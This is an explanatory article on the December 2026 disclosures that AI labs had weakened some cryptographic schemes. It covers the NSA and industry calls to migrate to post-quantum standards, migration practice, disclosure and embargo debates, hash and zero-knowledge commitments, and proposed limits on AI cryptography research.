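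The NSA also used stronger language in its 2 December announcement, describing the discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computing, as a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, as quoted by Tangermann (2026) in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*. A threat can be significant without being immediate, as Shor's algorithm has been for decades. Tangermann's headline went beyond anything the agency had announced. Mowshowitz wrote on 5 December that, as far as anyone outside knew, "cracked" was the wrong word.

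CyberScoop, by contrast, was too reassuring in one passage, where it took the joint statement to suggest that the companies' technology was not close to completely breaking any form of modern cryptography. The same article was more accurate elsewhere, reporting that neither the companies nor the government had disclosed whether the findings completely break the affected schemes or only weaken the assumptions behind them.

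### Why cryptographers said so little

Independent cryptographers had reviewed the lattice papers in detail, but the joint statement drew no comparable public response in its first two days. Soghoian, who works on privacy, cybersecurity and national security, wrote that the experts who could explain the situation "are staying quiet". That description remained in the post after a 7 December update that took account of the joint statement. Axios, Fortune and CyberScoop did not quote any independent cryptographer on the withheld findings in their reports on the statement.

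The companies cited one eminent cryptographer, Shafi Goldwasser. She was discussing whether to slow this kind of research, and she wrote before the joint statement appeared, so the citation is not an outside endorsement of their claims about their findings.

Cryptographers who knew only what the companies had published had almost nothing to assess. CIRG could estimate the resources the lattice attack would need because it had the draft, but the joint statement lacks the details needed for such an estimate. Anyone briefed confidentially would know more but, like Prince, might not be free to share it. Like the labs' silence in November, the experts' silence is therefore not a sign of alarm or of agreement with the companies.

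## What did Google, other companies and governments tell people to do?

On Wednesday 2 December, three days before the labs confirmed their part, the US government and eight technology companies told organizations to move to NIST's post-quantum standards sooner than planned. They did not explain what the labs had found. Most experts who commented agreed that organizations should move, but differed over how quickly. Some readers wondered why anyone should adopt lattice-based schemes two days after Anthropic had published an attack on them.

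### Three statements in one day

The broadest statement came from the NSA, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. In the text the NSA published, the three agencies said that American "SI" companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. SI, short for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but still wanted industry to upgrade quickly. They called this their "current assessment" and made it in consultation with those companies, so it could change and was not fully independent.

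The NSA also issued its own, more detailed advisory. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, was surprised by it and called such a warning "quite rare", according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle then endorsed the government's guidance in a two-sentence statement, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026). They urged organizations to "accelerate the migration as soon as possible" and said they were helping governments and others to do so. They set no date and did not mention any discovery.

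All three statements date from 2 December. The companies released theirs very late that Wednesday night, according to AppleInsider's *Apple, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic all urge adoption of post-quantum encryption* (2026). It was already Thursday in Europe, so some coverage dates the companies' statement to 3 December.

### What the NSA asked for

The NSA (2026) addressed its advisory to the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, meaning the government's classified and military networks. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that "we and everyone else" should take the steps in the advisory.

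In its press release the NSA asked these organizations to:

- list everything that depends on cryptography, including public-key schemes, digital signatures and the checks that devices make on their own software;
- give priority to the signatures on firmware, the software built into a device, because these may be impossible to change after purchase;
- require the NSA's approved post-quantum algorithms in new contracts;
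- plan the transition for equipment already in use, and replace hardware where necessary;
- make sure systems have enough spare processing power and memory for later changes of algorithm;
- track and report the systems that remain vulnerable to quantum computers.

The advisory also covers websites and other online services. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA wants their operators to move to TLS 1.3, the latest version of the protocol that browsers use for secure connections. Only that version supports post-quantum key exchange.

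For systems that cannot move yet, the NSA suggested larger versions of established schemes, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. Factoring a key of that length takes several million times as much work as factoring RSA-2048, by the formula for the number field sieve. The protection is temporary because a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would need only a few times as much work to factor the longer key.

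The list of methods that the NSA told operators to find and remove is poor evidence of which algorithms the labs had weakened, though some readers tried to use it that way. As Matishak and Martin pointed out, the NSA did not say that anyone had broken the listed methods, and it does not currently approve any of them for national security systems. The security specialist Ryan Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, compared the advisory with earlier guidance and found that the NSA already preferred the same alternatives. He would have expected the same choices with or without a new attack.

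### Google's position

Google had called for a faster migration well before December. It announced on 25 March that it would finish its own by 2029, according to *Cloudflare Joins Google* (2026). At about the same time, its researchers said they had improved the quantum algorithm for attacking elliptic curves. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* reported that Google released a zero-knowledge proof instead of the algorithm itself. Such a proof can convince others that Google has the algorithm without revealing it.

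Months before Aaronson's post, Google had said publicly that it was withholding a result in cryptanalysis. It also said what the result attacks and that the attack needs a quantum computer, which is far more than OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed about the withheld findings. The zero-knowledge proof gave outsiders a reason to believe Google's claim without trusting the company.

Google signed the eight-company statement, but that doesn't show whether it has further results. It had supported faster migration since March, so it had reason to sign either way, and companies such as Oracle signed too. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed the confirmation of 5 December. The weaknesses in old 1,024-bit RSA keys that Google DeepMind announced in November are a separate matter.

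Cloudflare, which carries a significant share of the world's web traffic, adopted Google's 2029 target on 7 April. On 2 December its chief executive, Matthew Prince, gave the most urgent advice of any signatory in a post quoted by Ma. "Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it," he wrote. Prince suggested that "post-AI" might be a better name for the new standards than "post-quantum". Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the migration because it sells services that use the new standards, but it had also received a briefing that most of its customers had not.

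### Whose deadline is when

OpenAI and Anthropic set the earliest date for a complete migration. They had planned to finish "several years out" but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and to migrate their critical systems sooner.

| Who | What has to happen | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers of new US national security systems | New equipment must be able to use post-quantum schemes | From 1 January 2027 |
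| OpenAI and Anthropic | Own systems migrated | First half of 2027 |
| Google and Cloudflare | Own systems migrated | 2029 |
| Owners of older US national security systems | Equipment that cannot migrate phased out | 2030 |
| US federal agencies, most important systems | Key exchange replaced | 2030 |
| US federal agencies, most important systems | Signatures replaced | 2031 |
| US federal agencies, everything else | Migration finished | 2035 |

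The two rows on national security systems come from an October announcement by the NSA (2026), which predates the December warning. The advisory came out 30 days before the first deadline in those rows.

Press accounts disagree about the deadline for civilian agencies to complete the transition. Otto wrote that Executive Order 14412, which President Trump signed on 22 June, moved it from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin reported that 2035 is still the final date, with earlier deadlines for the most valuable systems. Cloudflare's *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone* also gives a deadline of 31 December 2031 for signatures, which is inconsistent with a 2030 deadline for everything. The 2030 deadline most likely applies to key exchange on important systems. OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the White House budget office's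 instructions for carrying out the order, requires each agency to rank its systems and write a plan.

In a 2024 draft, NIST proposed to discourage the use of RSA-2048 after 2030 and forbid it after 2035. According to Soghoian, NIST said on 3 December that it was reassessing its older standards and would soon publish a faster timetable for retiring them.

The labs' date is a poor guide to what other organizations can manage. OpenAI and Anthropic are young companies without much old equipment, while a government may have to replace hardware in ships and satellites. The labs also did not define "migration". If a customer's software supports only the older key exchange, a lab's server must either accept it or refuse the connection. A public website cannot use post-quantum certificates until browsers accept them.

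### How an organization migrates

A hospital, for example, uses public-key cryptography on its website, on the link that carries patient records between sites, in staff identity cards and in scanners that check their own updates. Most of it came built into products from different suppliers, so probably nobody has a complete list. The first task is to make one that shows each system's scheme, what the scheme protects and who can change it.

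The hospital then ranks its systems. The link between sites should come near the top, because patient records must stay private for decades. The opening hours on the public website need no secrecy, although its login page does. A scanner may also rank high, because a forged update could harm patients and only the manufacturer can replace the mechanism that checks updates.

Key exchange usually comes next. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library of the programming language Go, told anyone without post-quantum key exchange to start there in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026). It is the easier half of the migration because only the two ends of the connection need an upgrade, as Sharon Goldberg of Cloudflare explained in *Cloudflare Follows Google, Sets 2029 Deadline To Go Quantum-Proof*. The browser offers both a new and an old method, and the server picks the new one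 if it can, so an outdated browser still connects as before. The usual post-quantum method adds little more than a kilobyte in each direction.

Much of this has already happened. In April, Cloudflare reported that over 65% of the human traffic it handled used post-quantum encryption. The figure is eight months old, covers only one company's network, and doesn't measure the use of post-quantum signatures, where progress has been much slower.

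Replacing signatures involves more parties, because certificate authorities have to issue new certificates and browser makers have to accept them. The new signatures are also large. About five signatures and two public keys are typically sent before a secure web page begins to load. Together they take up 448 bytes with common elliptic-curve schemes and 14,724 bytes with the smallest version of ML-DSA.

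A new certificate does not protect a website's visitors as long as their browsers accept old-style ones, because an attacker who could forge old-style signatures could present a fake old-style certificate instead. Browsers therefore have to stop trusting the old schemes eventually, and when they do, any website or device that has not migrated will stop working for their users. Bitcoin is harder to migrate because no company can update it for everyone. Its users would have to agree on a new signature scheme, and each owner would then have to move their coins.

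The usual order, with key exchange first, does not suit long-lived hardware. A device may check its updates with a public key that the factory permanently stored in a chip. If someone later learns to forge signatures for that key, the owner has to replace the device. For this reason, the NSA wants buyers to insist on post-quantum firmware signatures when they buy equipment, and Hurst thought the NSA's urgency made sense for people who may run the same equipment for decades.

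### Why traffic recorded today matters

The NSA said that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they have the means, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". It named no adversary and gave no figures, but recording traffic is much easier than breaking its encryption. The recording includes the public halves of the temporary keys, so anyone who later learns to calculate a secret half from a public one can read the whole conversation. Modern software deletes the temporary keys afterwards, but that does not prevent this attack, because the attacker can calculate the secret halves without stealing them.

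Migration protects only what people send after it. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the resulting problem as an inequality. If x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years that migration takes and z the years until someone can break the old scheme, then some secrets will leak whenever

x + y > z.

Suppose the hospital needs 25 years of privacy and takes five years to migrate. The last records it sends under the old scheme must stay private until 30 years from now, so the hospital is already late unless the old scheme stays secure that long. Before November, most people thought of z as the time until a large quantum computer arrives. The withheld findings make z harder to estimate because only a few people know whether they shorten it.

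An attacker usually has to break each recorded conversation separately, because each has its own temporary keys. If each break takes a lot of resources, only valuable targets are worth attacking. Diplomats therefore have much more reason to worry about old recordings than someone who checked a bank balance in 2024.

Nobody can use a forged signature to impersonate a server in a conversation that has already ended, so engineers had felt able to put off replacing signatures. Valsorda thought post-quantum authentication had gone "from a later thing to a now thing". This is a reasonable response even without knowing what the labs found, because a better algorithm can appear suddenly and run on existing machines, whereas a large quantum computer would take years to build and outsiders would probably notice its progress.

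### How much hurry is sensible

Rob Joyce, a former senior NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. According to Soghoian, Joyce thought migration should be treated as a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. Soghoian feared something like the year 2000 bug repairs, but without the years of planning and testing. A rushed change can take important systems offline, causing certain harm in exchange for protection against an attack that may not be usable yet.

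British advice was similar. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, wanted organizations with sensitive data or complicated systems to speed up, but recommended "a measured approach" for most users, according to Otto. He suggested that these users adopt the NCSC's recommended settings for secure connections and ask their cloud providers about their plans. If an organization rents its servers, the provider may do much of the work. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but wanted companies to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

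These positions are closer than they sound. Making an inventory and turning on post-quantum key exchange where the software already supports it are cheap and unlikely to cause an outage, so there is little reason to delay either. Replacing certificates and hardware too quickly could do damage. Companies that sell migration tools were among those urging speed. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, one such company, called the NSA's alert "yet another wake-up call", but acknowledged that critical infrastructure operators may lack the money and staff to move quickly.

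Individuals can do little except install updates. In ABC News' *Why you don't need to panic about encryption* (2026), the lattice cryptographer Chris Peikert saw "no cause for any immediate alarm". He said cryptographers leave such large safety margins that a somewhat weakened scheme can still do its job. This is true of schemes in general, but he did not say how much the labs had weakened any of them.

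### Why move to lattices just after an attack on them?

Anthropic's lattice papers weakened in theory the two schemes that most organizations are adopting, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. NIST nevertheless remained confident in its standards, and the NSA left its lattice recommendations unchanged. Anthropic joined the call to adopt the schemes two days after publishing its attack.

The best argument for moving anyway is that the lattice attack needs a quantum computer, and quantum computers would break the older schemes long before they could run it. The company Oratomic estimated in the spring that about 10,000 physical qubits would be enough to break a common elliptic-curve scheme, Help Net Security reported. Anthropic's lattice attack would need a far larger machine. Someone who avoids ML-KEM for fear of quantum computers and keeps RSA is therefore using the scheme those computers threaten far more.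 The withheld findings are another reason to move, since the labs say the findings don't affect NIST's standards.

Security consultants at the firm Latacora accepted this reasoning. Latacora's *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026) called the lattice paper an impressive academic result but "certainly no reason to avoid rolling out" post-quantum schemes. Valsorda found the paper somewhat reassuring, because it showed that the labs had been attacking ML-KEM and ML-DSA and that this was the best they had found. His argument is weaker because the labs do not publish everything they find, but it became stronger on 5 December, when both labs said explicitly that their unpublished findings did not affect the standards. Neither his argument nor the labs' assurance rules out a better attack next year.

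Hybrid schemes provide some insurance against that. A hybrid key exchange runs an old method and a new one side by side, which gives the browser and server two shared secrets, s₁ and s₂. They then calculate the key from both:

K = H(s₁, s₂),

where H is a hash function. Someone who knows only one of the secrets learns nothing useful about K, so an attacker has to break both methods. The most common hybrid on the web pairs an elliptic-curve exchange with ML-KEM, and the older half adds only 32 bytes in each direction.

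An organization cannot tell whether the withheld findings affect the older half of its hybrid, but if they do, it still has the full protection of ML-KEM. If someone finds a practical attack on ML-KEM instead, the older half still protects the connection until someone can break that too. Apart from some added complexity, a hybrid is therefore at least as good as either method alone.

Governments and cryptographers do not entirely agree on hybrids. CIRG encouraged their use. In March, Morgan Stern (2026), who leads the NSA's work on quantum resistance, presented a list of approved algorithms that has ML-KEM-1024 for key exchange and ML-DSA-87 for signatures, neither paired with an older algorithm. These are the largest versions of the two schemes, so they leave the widest margin against the lattice attack. A single scheme is also simpler to build and test, and has no older half to remove later.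 But it provides no backup if lattice schemes are broken, and for ordinary web traffic, where the hybrid is already in use and adds little overhead, CIRG's advice seems better.

For firmware, where a mistake would be hardest to correct, the NSA avoids lattices and approves two signature schemes, LMS and XMSS, that rely only on hash functions. Each signature uses up part of the secret key, so the signer must keep an exact count to ensure that no part is used twice. A manufacturer that signs a few updates a year can do this safely, but a busy web server could not.

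Hurst wanted organizations to speed up the migration and make sure they could change algorithms again without an outage, which depends partly on spare capacity. A public key for HQC, the code-based scheme NIST has chosen as an alternative to ML-KEM, takes about 2,200 bytes at the lowest security level, compared with 800 for ML-KEM. A device with only enough memory for the smaller key could not switch to HQC if someone broke the lattice-based schemes, including ML-KEM.

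## Should the findings, and the rumours, have been made public?

By 2 December, after a week of rumours and no technical explanation, governments and companies were telling everyone to replace old encryption. Some critics thought Aaronson should have kept quiet about results he hadn't seen, while others thought the labs were wrong to keep results secret. By the following weekend people were also arguing over whether the US government should stop the labs from looking for new ones.

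### The complaints about Aaronson's post

On 1 December, Ben Recht made the most detailed case against Aaronson's post. He blamed AI companies, "cryptocurrency peddlers" and theoretical computer scientists for the whisper campaign that led from Aaronson's "bombshells" to Musk's endorsement of the RSA rumour. Recht took Anthropic's lattice algorithm to be the bombshell and called it a "total nothing result".

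Recht assumed that the lattice papers were all the labs had, but within a day, on 2 December, US agencies disclosed that there was more. He also left out the anonymous posts about RSA that were circulating before Aaronson wrote anything. But his complaint about Aaronson's conduct doesn't depend on whether the rumours proved true, because the later confirmation of real weaknesses doesn't change what Aaronson knew on 25 November. Someone who passes on a secondhand report that he can't describe risks alarming people and costing them money.

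A Financial Times newsletter complained more mildly, calling Aaronson's post "a very annoying blog post". Aaronson first wrote that the newspaper had called him annoying, but a reader pointed out that it had meant the post. The irritation is understandable, because Aaronson had told readers that something enormous was coming and then referred anyone worried about their money elsewhere.

Bode (2026), in *Quantum Computing Encryption Circle Jerk*, put more of the blame on the press. He complained of "countless credulous stories" and linked to examples in the Guardian, the Independent and the Financial Times. He has a point, because reporters could have quoted the doubts Aaronson included in his post. Still, Aaronson is a well-known professor, and he should have expected people to skip those doubts and quote "virtually certain" and "bombshells", especially under a headline that repeated one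 expletive four times.

Other critics had weaker arguments. One man wanted the University of Texas to fire Aaronson for suggesting that ordinary computers could threaten encryption, which he believed only quantum computers could do. No law of mathematics limits that threat to quantum computers, and ordinary chips had factored a 270-digit number in September. According to Aaronson, the man was an investor in D-Wave, which makes quantum computers.

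### Aaronson's defence

On 30 November Aaronson replied that his crime was to have "refused to lie" when commenters on his blog asked him directly. He said his rule for 21 years had been to answer every question as openly and honestly as he could. He compared himself to a man who has heard meowing from a bag and is almost certain it contains a cat. Other people have told the man that the bag also holds venomous snakes and live Ebola. He can't dismiss those stories, and he doesn't know how much to believe them.

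Nobody has shown that Aaronson said anything he didn't believe. In the original post he explained that people had been "hounding" him and that he did not want to be responsible for spreading unverified rumours. But instead of lying or posting, he could have said that he wouldn't discuss it. Because he answers everything, a refusal would also have been a hint, though a much weaker one. He also moved his answer from the comments to a post that far more people would read.

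The story of the cat is tidier than what Aaronson wrote on 25 November, which didn't separate a harmless result he was sure of from dangerous ones he had only heard about. He drew that distinction on 27 November, once he had specific information. In that post he said he was trying to be "both truthful *and* responsible", and that this was hard. He could have managed it better by waiting those two days, although he had no way of knowing how soon he would learn more.

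There is little evidence for the argument his defenders might make that the post forced the authorities to speak. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the NSA issued its public warning sooner than even the companies had expected. He attributed the hurry to what the labs had been telling the agency in private since the summer and to officials' fear of theft, and did not mention the rumours as a cause. Readers could do little with the post, because it named no system and gave no advice on encryption.

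### How much of Bitcoin's fall to blame on the post

Bitcoin's 15% drop on 3 December did a great deal of damage, but Aaronson's post may not have caused it. The drop came eight days after the post and one day after the US warning. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, says the warning triggered the decline.

The timing supports Reuters. Bitcoin trades day and night, including on Thanksgiving, so investors frightened by the post could have sold within hours. They had much better reasons to sell a week later. By then, the NSA had told operators of the most sensitive networks to hurry, and eight large companies had backed the advice. On 3 December, Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced that they would move away from P-256, a common elliptic curve. This was part of the general migration and does not show which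 algorithms the labs had weakened, but Bitcoin's signatures also use an elliptic curve.

Fear about encryption seems to have driven at least part of Bitcoin's fall. On 4 December, the South African site TechCentral ran a headline about "quantum-safe" tokens surging while Bitcoin sank. Both would probably have fallen in a general retreat from cryptocurrency. *Encryption isn't broken. The way AI labs handled it is* (Vegter, 2026), published later on the same site, called the scare overblown.

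The charge that the blog post directly caused Bitcoin's 15% fall doesn't fit the dates. The post may have contributed indirectly, by preparing investors to think the worst when the official warning came, but nobody can tell from a price chart how large any such effect was.

### The case for waiting

Security researchers long ago worked out a compromise for software bugs, called coordinated disclosure. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), a Google paper, summarizes it as publication after an embargo that gives people time to fix the vulnerable systems. It works well when a company can write a patch in a few weeks.

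A mathematical weakness is much harder to handle this way, because repairing it requires a migration that takes years. An embargo that lasted until every US federal agency had migrated would run until 2035. Craig Gidney, who worked on Google's attack, thought the "sheer scale of the problem" made the usual procedure questionable. A lab has to choose between publishing while many systems are still exposed and keeping the weakness secret for years, when somebody else may discover it.

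On 3 December, Mallory Knodel argued for patience, citing the lattice papers as an example. Anthropic had shown drafts to cryptographers, CIRG had prepared its advice, and the papers and the assessment came out together. Knodel wished everyone had waited for that instead of indulging in "breathless commentary". She said rumours and hype at such moments can do more harm to trust in secure communication than the weaknesses themselves. She wanted journalists and policymakers to turn to independent cryptographers, standards bodies and the established channels for reporting vulnerabilities.

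Recht considered the same two weeks and concluded that there had been "absolutely no need to embargo these results". Nobody could use the attack, so there was no need for time to prepare for it. Aaronson, the main target of Recht's criticism, partly agreed, and wrote that he didn't understand why Anthropic hadn't released the paper once the rumours started.

Recht weakened his argument by beginning that sentence with "Knowing what we know now". On 16 November outsiders had only just seen the draft, and they spent the next two weeks checking it and working out how impractical it was. Aaronson's objection is harder to answer. By 28 November the reviewers had had the draft for twelve days and the Guardian was writing about bank transactions. An early release, with a note that CIRG's assessment would follow, would probably have calmed people.

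Knodel's advice is also hard for the public to follow. People can wait patiently for a statement if they know that one is coming and roughly what it will cover. CIRG announced on its website that a statement was coming, but gave no subject or date. Nobody even promised to publish the withheld findings later.

Hoaxers can exploit that kind of gap. Mowshowitz reports that the investor Martin Shkreli teased the internet on 4 December with a claim of a proof that P = BQP. Such a proof would mean that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time any problem that quantum computers can, including factoring. Mark Chen of OpenAI had to deny it outright. OpenAI had stayed silent about the RSA rumour a week earlier, so people could now wonder why it denied only the later rumour.

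### A hash that gave away its secret

Even a justified embargo stops outsiders from checking the work. When Daniel Simon posted his quantum algorithm in August, three researchers could raise a serious objection because they could read his draft. Nobody outside a small group can check the withheld findings this way. Cryptographers have invented ways to prove part of a claim while keeping the rest secret, and people tried two of them in 2026.

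The simpler one is to publish a hash, a fingerprint that OpenAI and Anthropic could have used to date their findings. Charles Hoskinson, who founded the company behind the Cardano cryptocurrency, had received a briefing on Anthropic's lattice work. On 29 November he posted a hash of the main paper's title on X so that he could later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono had worked out the title by 7:10 the next morning, and Anthropic didn't publish until that evening.

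DeBono did not run the hash function backwards. He used two AI models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Fable, to come up with plausible titles until one matched. In symbols, Hoskinson had published

c = H(m),

where m is the title and H the hash function. Anyone can calculate H(m′) for a guess m′ and compare the answer with c. A match all but proves the guess right.

A title is easy to guess because it has to make sense. Suppose somebody has worked out most of the words and has ten plausible choices for each of the other nine. That makes a billion candidates, and a single modern graphics chip can hash them all in about a second. A secret with only two possible values, such as the result of a coin toss, takes at most two guesses.

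The cure is to join a long random string r to the message before hashing:

c = H(r, m).

Hoskinson would have kept r secret and revealed it with the title. Until then, even someone who guessed the right title couldn't confirm it without also guessing r. If r has 128 binary digits, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities for each candidate title. A machine testing a billion billion of them a second would need around ten trillion years to try them all. With the string added, Hoskinson could still have proved afterwards that he had known the title.

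The random string must stay secret until the hashed text is revealed. Websites add a random string, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, so that a thief has to attack every password separately, but they store the salt next to the hash. A salt published beside Hoskinson's hash would not have stopped DeBono, who could have copied it into his program.

The leak did little harm because the attack needs a machine nobody has. But specialists learned from it what kind of result to expect, and Aaronson explained it to his readers hours before the paper appeared. Even a properly made hash would have proved only that Hoskinson knew a title, not that the theorem was true.

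### What Google proved in March, and what it hid

A zero-knowledge proof can do more, convincing someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that look the same to a colour-blind friend. The friend holds them behind their back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and you say whether they swapped. If you couldn't tell the balls apart, you would be right half the time by luck, so the chance of 20 correct answers in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red.

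On 31 March 2026 Google announced a quantum attack on the elliptic curve that Bitcoin uses that needs fewer resources than earlier attacks. It estimated that fewer than 1,200 logical qubits would be enough. A logical qubit is a reliable unit that engineers would have to build from many physical qubits. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that Willow, Google's fastest superconducting quantum processor, has 105 physical qubits.

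Most of the attack's computation is repeated addition of points on the curve, so the computing resources it needs depend on how compact a circuit can do one addition. Google kept its circuit secret but published a zero-knowledge proof that it had a circuit of a stated size that adds points correctly "on most inputs", which is all the attack requires.

To make the proof, Google wrote a program that takes the secret circuit and tests it on nine thousand random inputs. A tool called SP1 then produced a proof that the program had run properly and that the circuit had passed. Nine thousand tests may sound few for a curve with about 2²⁵⁶ points, but they are plenty. A circuit that went wrong on only 1% of inputs would pass them all with probability

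0.99⁹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁴⁰,

as long as nobody could choose the inputs to suit the circuit.

The proof established the size and reliability of one component without revealing its design. Readers had to judge the rest from the open part of the paper, including the argument that this component determines the resources needed for the whole attack. The claim that early quantum computers might break a key in as little as nine minutes also depends on assumptions about machines that don't exist.

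Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* presented the proof as a way for others to verify the estimate without leaking "sensitive attack details". Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography consultancy, thought this was a reasonable answer to a disclosure problem with "no good precedent".

Within about two weeks of the publication of Google's zero-knowledge proof, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presented a forged proof of a circuit better than Google's on every measure. Trail of Bits had no such circuit and had forged the proof by exploiting bugs in Google's testing program. Google fixed the program, and the bugs did not affect its scientific claims. Until the fix, though, anyone who accepted Google's proof was trusting the company's honesty and programming more than they realized.

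The secret didn't last long either. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reported on 2 June that others had matched and then improved on the hidden design in about two months. Gidney described the zero-knowledge proof as a compromise between publishing and keeping quiet, and hadn't expected it to last the year. Once researchers knew that a circuit of that size existed, they knew it was worth looking for. Two months is short compared with a migration that takes years, but people planning one had Google's estimate from the first day.

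OpenAI and Anthropic could not simply copy this in December, because they had decided not to name the algorithms. A zero-knowledge proof hides the method, but the statement it proves has to be public, and a useful statement would have to say which scheme the attack weakens.

### Limits on the research itself

Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, was willing to let labs hold back dangerous results while others prepared repairs, but she objected to slowing the research. Her 4 December piece, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), argued that people can trust a scheme only if it has withstood determined attacks. She wrote that mathematical discoveries don't stay within one country or a few laboratories, so slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making them too. As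 Fortune noted, Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products and so has an interest in public confidence in cryptography.

The slowdown she worried about had already begun. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of the two people said Anthropic had been on hold since October. Google's work stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that all three had complied. Christopher Soghoian had described a shutdown imposed by the NSA, whereas Geo News reported only a request. Anthropic published its lattice papers during this period, so the pause evidently didn't forbid releasing finished work.

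The same two people said the NSA was also considering permanent rules. These might require US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit customers' use of commercial models to find weaknesses, and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

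The risk of theft is the best argument for a pause. According to VandeHei, the labs told the government that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. Goldwasser's argument deals with rivals who make the discovery themselves. Rivals who can't yet do that may still be able to steal the result, but only if the labs have produced it.

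The protection is limited, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, pointed out that the labs are still training better models, and that anyone who stole one could use it to do the research. He thought a halt might gain between a few months and a year or two. Meanwhile, nobody would know what was going to break, and things could break quickly if the labs resumed. He would still accept the pause if the consequences of continuing the research were bad enough.

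The harm from a pause depends on how far behind the rivals are, and estimates vary widely. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only 90 days. Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor, expected Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to make the same discoveries six to nine months later. Mowshowitz guessed closer to twelve. Anthropic had already been paused for nearly two months, which would use up most of a 90-day lead but only a sixth of a twelve-month one. This calculation is crude, since a lab whose models kept improving could catch up fast once it restarted. But Carter's main point was that rivals who made the discoveries first would be unlikely to warn anybody.

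Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government had "correctly" decided to set the rules. In the same podcast he gave a reason to be careful with a pause, which is that designing a stronger algorithm means looking for attacks on it, and those attacks may also work on older algorithms. The NSA therefore can't easily halt the search for weaknesses without also slowing the design of replacements, at a time when CIRG wants a wider variety of schemes.

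"There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters, but Mowshowitz thought governments could in practice suppress most work of this kind. The American government can probably restrain the three American companies that reported their findings to it, but it has no such power over a laboratory in China.

In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, a commentary for a Washington think tank, Daniel Castro (2026) objected to the NSA's record. He recalled the Clipper Chip of 1993, a government design for encryption hardware in which officials would have held copies of the keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the government eventually dropped the plan. Castro also recalled Dual_EC_DRBG, a NIST standard for producing the random numbers from which software makes keys. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 exposed the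 NSA's secret efforts to weaken cryptography, including its influence on Dual_EC_DRBG, and NIST later withdrew the standard.

The Clipper Chip is a loose comparison, because that fight was over access to people's messages, not research. Dual_EC_DRBG is directly relevant to the proposal to give the NSA a first look, because the agency breaks codes as well as protecting them, and it would learn of each weakness before most of the people who have to repair it. The NSA did warn the public on 2 December, faster than the companies had expected, but it named no algorithm, so outsiders can't tell whether it passed on everything it knew.

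A clearance rule would also leave fewer people to check the work. One of Reuters' sources said some cryptographers from outside the United States might have their own results classified and lose access to them. At least five of CIRG's 21 members work at institutions abroad, and a clearance rule in force in November might have barred them from reading Anthropic's lattice paper.
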